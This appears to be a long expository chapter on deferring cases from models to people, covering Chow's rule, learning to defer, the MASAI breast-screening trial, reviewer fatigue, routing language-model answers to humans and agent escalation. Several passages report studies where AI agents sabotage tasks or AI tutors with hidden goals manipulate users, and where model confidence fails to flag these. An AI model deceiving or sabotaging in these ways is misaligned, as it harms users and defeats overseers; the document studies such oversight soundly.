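Unlike requesting a training label, deferring a case to a person makes sense only if it lowers the chance of a wrong decision on that case by enough to justify the person's time. The oldest rule for choosing which cases to defer is based only on the model's confidence. Later rules also account for how many cases people have time for and how often they are wrong.

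### A threshold on confidence

C. K. Chow studied classifiers that can decline to answer in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and handing over a case costs a fixed amount c. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability of p, letting it decide costs 1 − p on average, so the system should

hand over the case if 1 − p > c

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a rule under which the model predicts only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.05, the model decides a case when its confidence is at least 95 per cent and hands the other cases to a person.

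Some errors are worse than others, and the rule can allow for this by comparing c with the expected loss from the model's best available decision. Suppose a missed bleed has a loss of 20, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and the model gives a head scan a 3 per cent chance of showing a bleed. Calling the scan normal has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, and calling it a bleed has an expected loss of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97. The smaller loss is still far above c = 0.05, so the scan should go to a doctor even though the model is 97 per cent sure that it is normal.

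Chow's rule also needs a calibrated model. If a model assigns 97 per cent confidence to cases it gets right only 90 per cent of the time, it never hands those cases to a person, even though its average loss on them is 0.10, twice the loss from a review.

### Fixing the share of cases the model decides

Hospitals can often say how many scans their doctors can read more easily than they can put a price on each reading. In selective prediction, the developer uses that limit to set the coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides itself. The model keeps the cases it is most confident about. Its confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, as long as they put the cases in the right order.

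The usual way to judge such a system is a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases the model keeps against the share of cases it keeps. The first three columns of this table give points on the curve for a made-up model and 1,000 cases. The last two add a person who decides the remaining cases and is wrong 8 per cent of the time.

| Coverage | Model's errors | Risk | Person's errors | Total errors |
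|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | 9.5% | 0 | 95 |
| 95% | 71 | 7.5% | 4 | 75 |
| 85% | 41 | 4.8% | 12 | 53 |
| 70% | 17 | 2.4% | 24 | 41 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 40 | 45 |
| 0% | 0 | – | 80 | 80 |

The risk falls as the model keeps fewer cases, but the total is lowest at 70 per cent coverage. Below that, the system hands over cases that the model gets right more often than the person does. The risk-coverage curve alone doesn't show this turning point because, as Mozannar and Sontag point out, selective prediction doesn't assume that anyone will take the rejected cases.

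Sometimes a system leaves a decision to a person when nobody has been assigned to make it. *Human-AI interaction* (Mozannar, 2022), a lecture on medical AI, describes a program that clinics in Thailand used to check photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The program rejected 20 per cent of the images because of poor lighting, old cameras and too little time to position patients. Nurses said they could read some of the blurry images themselves, but the patients had to travel to see an ophthalmologist, which the program was supposed to make unnecessary. In a later version of the project, an ophthalmologist graded the rejected images.

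### Counting the person's errors too

Learning to defer treats the person as a second decision-maker who also makes mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag describe the system with two functions. The classifier h gives an answer, and the rejector r is 1 if the system hands over the case and 0 if it doesn't. If y is the right answer and m is the person's answer, the zero-one loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

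Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is simply the share of cases that end in a wrong decision, whoever made it. To minimise it, the system should hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a cost of asking, which can vary from case to case. The comparison then becomes

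value of asking = model's chance of error − person's chance of error − cost of review

and the system should ask when the result is positive. The same comparison applies when a language model escalates a request, or when a system asks about a single concept instead of the whole decision.

Two cases with a review cost of 0.05 show how this differs from a confidence threshold.

| | Model's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of review | Value of asking |
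|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| Case B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The system should hand over case A and keep case B, although the model is much less sure about B. A cost of 0.05 means that the hospital will do up to 20 reviews to prevent one error. Preventing one error takes about 14 reviews for cases like A but 50 for cases like B, because the person finds cases like B nearly as hard as the model does.

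Any threshold on the model's confidence that sends A to the person will also send B, so no threshold can get both cases right. The model's uncertainty differs most from the value of asking a person where the same cases are difficult for both, because the person is then less able to help with the cases the model is uncertain about. Asking may also be worthwhile when the model's confidence is fairly high, if the person has information that the model lacks, such as a doctor who can examine the patient.

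If the system keeps case B, there is still a 30 per cent chance of error. Learning to defer only lets the system keep a case or hand it to a person, but for a case like this a third option may be better, such as ordering another test or finding a more specialised doctor.

The person's chance of error is also harder to estimate than the model's. To estimate it, the developer needs a record of the person's past answers and the correct answers from an independent source. If the hospital treats the doctor's own reading as the correct answer, she will appear to make no mistakes. A rule fitted to one doctor may also be wrong for the colleague who covers her shift.

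### Training a model to defer

The zero-one loss is hard to train on because a slight change to a network's weights usually leaves all its decisions, and therefore the number of errors, unchanged. The training algorithm then has no indication of whether the change was an improvement. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and models. A surrogate loss is a smoother function that is easier to minimise and whose best solution is close to that of the original. It is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule.

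Mozannar and Sontag constructed a consistent surrogate by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer. For each case, the network divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary labels and the option to defer. If q is the probability the network gives to an option, the loss on one training case is

surrogate loss = −log q(true label) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The first term rewards the network for giving the true label a high probability. The second applies only when the person was right, and rewards it for giving deferral a high probability. As the probabilities must add up to 1, the two terms compete, and the loss is lowest when

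q(label) = P(label | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x))

q(defer) = P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x))

In case A, suppose the model has two possible labels with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and the person is right with a probability of 0.92. The network's outputs should then be 0.44 and 0.08 for the labels and 0.48 for deferral, so it defers. In case B, the outputs are 0.41 for the best label and 0.42 for deferral. This version also defers there because it leaves out the cost of review. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general version that accepts a separate cost for each option.

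A simpler method is to train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and hand over a case if the second model is more confident than the classifier. This is consistent too, but Mozannar and Sontag show that it can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the person always classifies the larger of two groups correctly, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. Training the classifier alone fits the line to both groups and probably suits neither, while training it together with the rejector can leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well.

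This division of labour makes the system dependent on the person. If the person is ill, leaves or has no time, a classifier that has learned to ignore the larger group will do badly on it. A model trained to work without a person might have done better. A hospital that wants a fallback would have to test the classifier on the cases it normally hands over.

The evidence for these methods comes largely from simulated people. Mozannar and Sontag used some real human labels for everyday images, but in the chest X-ray experiment that Mozannar describes in his lecture, the "radiologist" was a program that was always right if the patient had a supporting device and right 70 per cent of the time otherwise. Such a clear pattern is presumably much easier to learn than a real radiologist's strengths and weaknesses.

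### Rationing the second reader in breast screening

A large Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested a related kind of triage with real patients and radiologists. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European breast screening, but MASAI used an AI risk score to determine whether a scan needed the second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the group.

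The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images, and the radiologists were told to display these marks only after reading the scan themselves. They were also supposed to recall about the riskiest 1 per cent of women for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

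| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

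AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether the interval-cancer rate with AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent higher than with double reading, rather than whether it was lower. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial passed that test.

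The trial did not establish that AI-supported screening *reduces* interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, also calls the 12 per cent reduction non-significant. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, overstates the result.

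The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from cancers found at screening. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). Because random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers overall, many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or never, without AI. Finding a tumour early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues think early detection is the better explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer.

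### Triage, marks and the reader who remained

MASAI compared two complete procedures, and triage was only one part of the new one. The radiologists in the AI group also saw the scores and the marks. Hernström and colleagues hoped that seeing the scores would help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Removing the second reader from more than nine scans in ten is unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found, so the increase probably came from the scores and marks. A third group with triage but no scores or marks could have shown whether it did.

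Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, gives a rough comparison with MASAI. Its radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. The smaller gain would fit the idea that much of MASAI's gain came from radiologists seeing the AI's results. But the studies also differed in software and design, which Hernström and colleagues give as possible reasons for the gap.

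A radiologist also read every scan in MASAI, so the program decided no case by itself and coverage was zero. The trial supports using a risk score to decide who gets a second opinion, but it provides no direct evidence about letting a model clear low-risk scans alone. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the procedure still needs at least one radiologist and that the study does not support replacing radiologists.

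The radiologists don't seem to have followed the program blindly. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. It's harder to know how low scores affected them. A low score might make a radiologist reading alone less careful.

The triage rule also differed from a confidence threshold. Even if all 338 cancers found at screening had been among the 3,800 examinations with a score of 10, fewer than 9 per cent of those examinations would have led to a diagnosis. "No cancer" was still the more likely answer for these examinations, so a rule that counted all errors equally would have given little reason to request a second reading. The triage rule used the score to assign second readers to the scans where a missed cancer was most likely, which makes sense because a miss is much worse than an unnecessary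 second reading.

The results may not apply in other settings. All the scans came from one make of mammography machine and went through one AI program, in a Swedish region where radiologists recall few women by international standards.

### When the reviewer tires

The rules so far treat the person's accuracy as fixed for a given kind of case, but it can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. They wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of healthy women in the early morning and 28 per cent in the late morning (specificities of 82.7 and 71.7 per cent). Time of day is only a stand-in for the number of cases read, though.

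Mou and colleagues also looked at people who had labelled everyday images online. They found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. These nine are only examples, so they don't show how common such a decline is.

Psychologists call this kind of decline over a long task the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites research on it, along with the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. A single case can't prove that the workload caused the mistake.

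Alert fatigue is a related problem in which people see so many warnings that they start dismissing them without much thought. In his lecture, Mozannar describes a study in which clinicians overrode about half of medication warnings, and about half of those overrides were appropriate. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all warnings, perhaps partly because of fatigue, and rightly dismissed another quarter. Sending fewer pointless warnings might help more than asking clinicians to pay attention.

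If a person's accuracy declines, the system should use their current chance of error to decide whether to defer. In case A, asking the doctor is worthwhile only while her chance of error is below 0.10. If it starts at 0.08 and rises by 0.001 with every scan she reads, similar scans stop being worth sending after she has read about 20.

The second change is that each handover affects later cases. Suppose instead that each scan she reads adds 0.0005 to her chance of error on every later scan that day. A scan like case A arrives in the morning, when asking her is worth 0.02. If she has to read 50 much more important scans in the afternoon, reading the morning scan would add 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025 expected errors to them. The system should keep the morning scan, even though she is fresh and would probably do better than the model.

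Mou and colleagues deal with the first change. Their system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and adjusts its deferrals accordingly. It beat ordinary learning to defer at classifying everyday images, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech, though the people in all three experiments were simulated. The system learns about the person only from cases it hands over, so if it stops sending scans to a tired doctor, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered. The correct answers it needs to check the person's work can also arrive late, so Mou and colleagues tested it with late, wrong and missing feedback. But in breast screening, it can take two years to find out that a radiologist missed a cancer.

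Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, also accounts for the second change. It counts the cases the person has already handled and learns a policy for the whole session, within set limits on how many cases she receives. Her simulated accuracy rises as she warms up and then falls. In one example it starts at 90 per cent, reaches 100 and declines towards 70. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage.

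The simulation favours FALCON to some extent, because the team trained and tested it on fatigue curves of the same general shape. The simulated person is also equally likely to be wrong about every image at a given workload. This removes the difference between case A and case B, so the results don't show how well the system would balance a person's tiredness against her particular strengths. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports another simulation with an assumed rate of tiring and no human participants. The fewest dangerous actions by an AI coding agent got through when the system referred 64 to 72 per cent of the agent's actions to the reviewer instead of all of them.

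MASAI can't fill the gap with data from real reviewers. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so the same radiologists read scans from both groups. If the lighter workload left them less tired, the women in both groups would have benefited, and comparing the groups would not show that benefit.

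## Can language models tell when they need a person?

Every deferral rule needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong. An image classifier provides one directly, because it computes a probability for each label. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and one answer can be worded in many ways. For example, the probability of a single answer may be split among "1912", "in 1912" and "the year the Titanic sank". Developers therefore have to build a confidence score by other means and check whether low scores identify the cases a person should see.

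### Getting a confidence score from a language model

The easiest method is self-report, which means prompting the model for the probability that its answer is right. The model generates this number as it does any other text, so the number isn't guaranteed to match the model's actual accuracy.

Another method runs the same question through the model many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and scores the most common answer by the share of runs that produce it. If 14 of 20 runs agree, the score is 0.70. Those 20 runs take about 20 times the computation of a single answer, and any mistake that the model makes every time gets a high score.

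Counting matches works for multiple choice but not for free text, where two samples can have the same meaning but different wording. Semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) first groups the samples by meaning. It then applies the formula for vote entropy, with samples in place of committee members and groups in place of labels. Twenty samples in groups of 14, 4 and 2 have an entropy of 1.16 bits, and the entropy is 0 if all twenty have the same meaning. Dividing the entropy by its maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives a confidence score.

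These raw scores tend to be badly calibrated, so developers often correct them using questions with known answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw score to actual accuracy. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and it can match more shapes but needs more data. If the model is right on only 80 per cent of the answers it scores at 0.95, either method will lower that score to about 0.80.

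But neither correction normally changes the order of the cases, which determines the ones a reviewer with limited time will see. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 0.70 confidence for every question is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. The usual measure of ordering is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

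### Dividing 952 questions between people and GPT-5-mini

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores can be used to divide work between people and a model. The 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, factual lookup, long documents, puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times. More than 420 people recruited online also answered them and could search the web. The team took a majority vote of up to three people per question.

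The team left one source out of the routing tests because the model got 98.3 per cent of that source's questions right. They used 40 per cent of the remaining questions to fit the calibration curves and the routing thresholds, and tested them on the other 952. Self-report with isotonic regression had the lowest average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so they used it as the confidence score.

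The model alone answered 68.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and the people answered 49.9 per cent correctly. The best routing rules reached 69.3 per cent, about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, so its results can't show whether routing helped slightly or not at all.

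### Why the router missed the useful questions

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. A perfect router could therefore have gained at most 8.9 points over the model, and the real routers gained 0.4 points.

Part of the problem is that the questions on which the model has low confidence are hard for the model, and many are hard for people too. On the 122 test questions from the low-confidence set, the model was right 37.7 per cent of the time and the majority answer from people was right 35.2 per cent of the time. These questions resemble case B in the previous section, where the model was unsure but asking a person was not worthwhile. People were also 19 percentage points less accurate than the model overall, so the fitted thresholds left 93 to 99 per cent of questions with the model.

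The model was also wrong with high confidence, especially about deception. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the best of 39 scoring methods had an AUROC of 0.81. On the three sources about deceptive assistants, all 39 were close to 0.50, the level of chance. In one of these sources, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may be sabotaging the task it appears to be doing. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40 per cent of the transcripts while remaining highly confident. Recalibration can't fix these scores because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

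The errors followed patterns that the model's confidence didn't reflect. In transcripts where an AI tutor had a hidden goal, people noticed social manipulation, such as a conversation that drifted towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. The 12 factual lookups that only people got right each needed just one search. Xu and colleagues suggest that a router might use the type of question, rather than confidence, to decide when to involve a person.

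### A task where routing worked

Routing had already succeeded on one narrower task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less.

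| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI on its low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the same items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Best routing, unassisted people | 89.3% | 69.3% |

The third and fourth rows explain most of the difference. The AI checker was more accurate than people overall in both studies, but in fact-checking its accuracy fell much faster than theirs as its confidence dropped. People got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the checker did, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it.

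When people also saw the checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict or reasoning, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. But some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, and practice probably helped. In a later round, the combined accuracy of the checker and practised, unassisted raters was 90.3 per cent. Showing these raters the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

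### Two candidate answers, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's answers on the low-confidence questions. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7.

| | Unassisted | With two candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
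| Questions the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Only the first of these gains was statistically significant, and it is the less useful kind for oversight, because a person who agrees with the model when it is right adds nothing new. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61 per cent of the time. The overall gain is also smaller under majority voting, with a rise from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent, or four questions out of 122.

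In the other condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and flagged those where its confidence was below 0.8. People had to answer the flagged subtasks and could correct the rest. The model then assembled a final answer. By majority vote, accuracy on the factual lookups rose from 45 to 55 per cent. Those questions often need several facts, which a person can look up one at a time.

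The rise on long documents was larger, from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, but people contributed almost nothing to the gain. The model flagged hardly any of those subtasks, and it scored the same 62.5 per cent alone. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from six correct answers out of 12 to one.

All 17 deception questions received wrong answers. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people who completed them had no chance to correct the mistake. Across all 122 questions, delegation lowered majority-vote accuracy from 35.2 to 29.5 per cent.

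These results come from one small model and people without specialist training. A radiologist or a lawyer might well know when to overrule a suggestion in her own field, and a stronger model might split up the questions better.

### A later test with Sonnet and Gemini

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale with models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive transcripts, and collected answers from 416 people. This time, majority votes of unassisted people were nearly as accurate as Sonnet, with 62.5 per cent of items correct against Sonnet's 65.3 per cent.

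People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5 per cent. Perfect routing, which sends each item to whichever would get it right, would therefore have reached 78 per cent accuracy. People's errors also correlated less with either model's (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so a person was a more independent check than a second model.

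The routers still found almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone. Self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, which is better than chance but too low to separate the two kinds of disagreement.

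They also tested the suggestion to route questions by type. A language model read each question and applied written rules based on the patterns in the earlier study, such as sending simple web lookups and cases of social manipulation to people. On average, this did about as well as the AI alone. It improved results on a dataset about lying but worsened them on one about cultural knowledge, so the patterns don't seem to apply reliably to new material.

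Access to a model's internals did not solve the problem either. The team trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. Probes are small classifiers that use a network's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. They helped on some datasets, but no method consistently beat the better single source.

Assistance made people less useful as a check on the models. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores, their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. A version of subtask delegation with Gemini produced a similar fall, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Accuracy rose on items the models got right, which hid much of the decline in the overall averages.

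These comparisons are less reliable than the routing results. It is unclear from the records whether people were randomly assigned to the conditions, and on two datasets the models had web search but the assistants did not. This difference may explain part of the 26-point fall in accuracy on factual lookups with three candidate answers.

### When does an agent stop and ask?

In the studies so far, software outside the model decided who would answer. An AI agent that books travel or changes code often has to decide for itself, before each action, whether to consult a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how eight language models make this choice.

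The tasks were yes-or-no predictions based on real records, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking and whether readers judged a comment toxic. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for example that a simple rule based on the applicant's credit score was right for 91 per cent of similar applications. The model made its prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

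If the person is always right, Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss from errors and questions combined. When an error is four times as bad as a question, for example, the model should ask the person whenever its chance of being right is below 75 per cent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first ran the models without stating any costs and estimated the accuracy at which each would escalate half the time. They call this accuracy the implicit threshold.

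| Family | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91% | mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% | Small 24B: 85% |

A value over 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the prompt did not say how to weigh errors against escalations. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini in the same workflow, the agent could nearly stop escalating cases. The larger model escalates less readily in this pair but more readily in the Qwen pair. The thresholds are also approximate, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

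The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80 per cent against an actual accuracy of 78, but only because large errors cancelled out. In individual conditions, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 too high.

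### What corrected the thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by that measure.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint about accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
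| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change did much alone. Longer reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and stating the costs had little effect until the model reasoned about what they implied.

Fine-tuning helped more. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice in nearly every test, including every test on film recommendations, a subject the training examples didn't cover.

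When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 per cent, and used it in the calculation. Its share of correct choices fell to about 84 per cent overall and to between 48 and 68 per cent at a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply a threshold but not to estimate its own chance of error. A deployer who wants this behaviour in practice needs to supply a measured accuracy for each kind of case, but an agent has no such figure for an unfamiliar case.

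### Does human input still add accuracy?

Jain and colleagues argue that complementarity should be an explicit goal of oversight, even if AI systems become better judges than people on most tasks. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that is better on average may still fail on cases that people get right. People and AI together may also be harder to exploit, because an output designed to fool one may not fool the other. And an AI judge might learn to deceive or sabotage, a risk institutions have far more experience managing in people.

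Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand, override and stop a system. An overseer who halts a failing program meets that requirement whether or not she improves its everyday accuracy, so the claim that the Article requires complementarity goes too far.

The objection is that the share of cases worth sending to a person shrinks as models improve. If an AI system is wrong on 1 per cent of cases, people can correct at most that 1 per cent, and those cases are much harder to find. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 per cent of cases, a person is wrong on 30 per cent, and their errors are independent. Sending the person a random case is then 1.7 times as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as the reverse. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 per cent and the person's to 10 per cent, the ratio is 11 to 1, so the router, which chooses the cases to send, has to be far more selective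 to avoid adding more errors than it removes.

Shi and colleagues' choice of datasets gives the objection some support. They kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, and they rejected datasets most often because AI already did too well. The model scored 95.8 per cent on one test of spotting hidden backdoors in code. People could correct Sonnet on 12.7 per cent of items, but those items came from tasks selected to be hard for AI, so the share across all oversight work is probably smaller.

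A shrinking share of cases can still contain the most important errors. An accuracy figure that counts a missed sabotage attempt and a wrong film date equally is therefore of little use in judging whether a human check is worthwhile. In both 2026 studies, people did comparatively well on deceptive behaviour, and in the earlier study confidence scores were least informative on those cases. These results suggest that a developer who wants people to catch deception should not rely on the model's confidence to choose which transcripts they review.

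Jain and colleagues also argue that people must remain involved because human values change and people are the source of information about them. Even if a model could predict a panel's decisions well enough to replace it, someone would still have to check the predictions against fresh human judgments, and repeat the check as opinions changed. This might take far fewer human judgments than reviewing individual decisions, but people would need to give them before seeing the model's answers.

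## How are models built so that a person can follow their reasoning?

Showing a reviewer the right case helps little if she can't tell that the decision is wrong. An interpretable model should let her compare each step of the calculation with what she knows about the case. Developers usually achieve this by restricting the model, before training, to a form such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate curves, and the form they choose affects what she can read.

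### Three senses of "interpretable"

People often call a model interpretable without saying what a person can do with it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three meanings:

- simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time;
- decomposability: each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp on its own;
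- algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

A linear model with 5,000 named inputs is decomposable because each weight shows how much one input adds to the score. Its training is also well understood, but the model is too large for a person to work through by hand. A person might follow one case through a large decision tree in a dozen steps but need days to read the whole tree, so Lipton suggests that simulatability may need two versions. Deep neural networks generally lack all three properties, and Lipton points out that people lack them too.

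Later authors use the terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three as nested, so that any model a person can simulate also has the other two properties. That doesn't hold under Lipton's definitions, because a poorly understood random search could find a three-line rule list that anyone can run by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output instead of the training procedure.

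The three properties help different people oversee a model. A reviewer with one case to decide needs a calculation short enough to follow. An auditor who inspects the system before anyone uses it needs parts that make sense separately, and the engineer who retrains it every month needs to know how training behaves. No type of model guarantees these properties, and Lipton notes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

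### Sparse trees and rule lists

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of tests, such as "Is the patient over 60?", until each case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The standard training algorithms are greedy, meaning they pick the best first test, then the best test within each branch, and never change earlier choices. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

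The alternative is to search for the tree that does best overall, with size as part of the measure. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use the objective

objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where a lower value is better. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. A tree with 4 leaves and 12 per cent error scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16, and beats one with 9 leaves and 9 per cent error, which scores 0.18. If λ is 0.005, the scores are 0.14 and 0.135, and the larger tree wins. The developer therefore decides how much training accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

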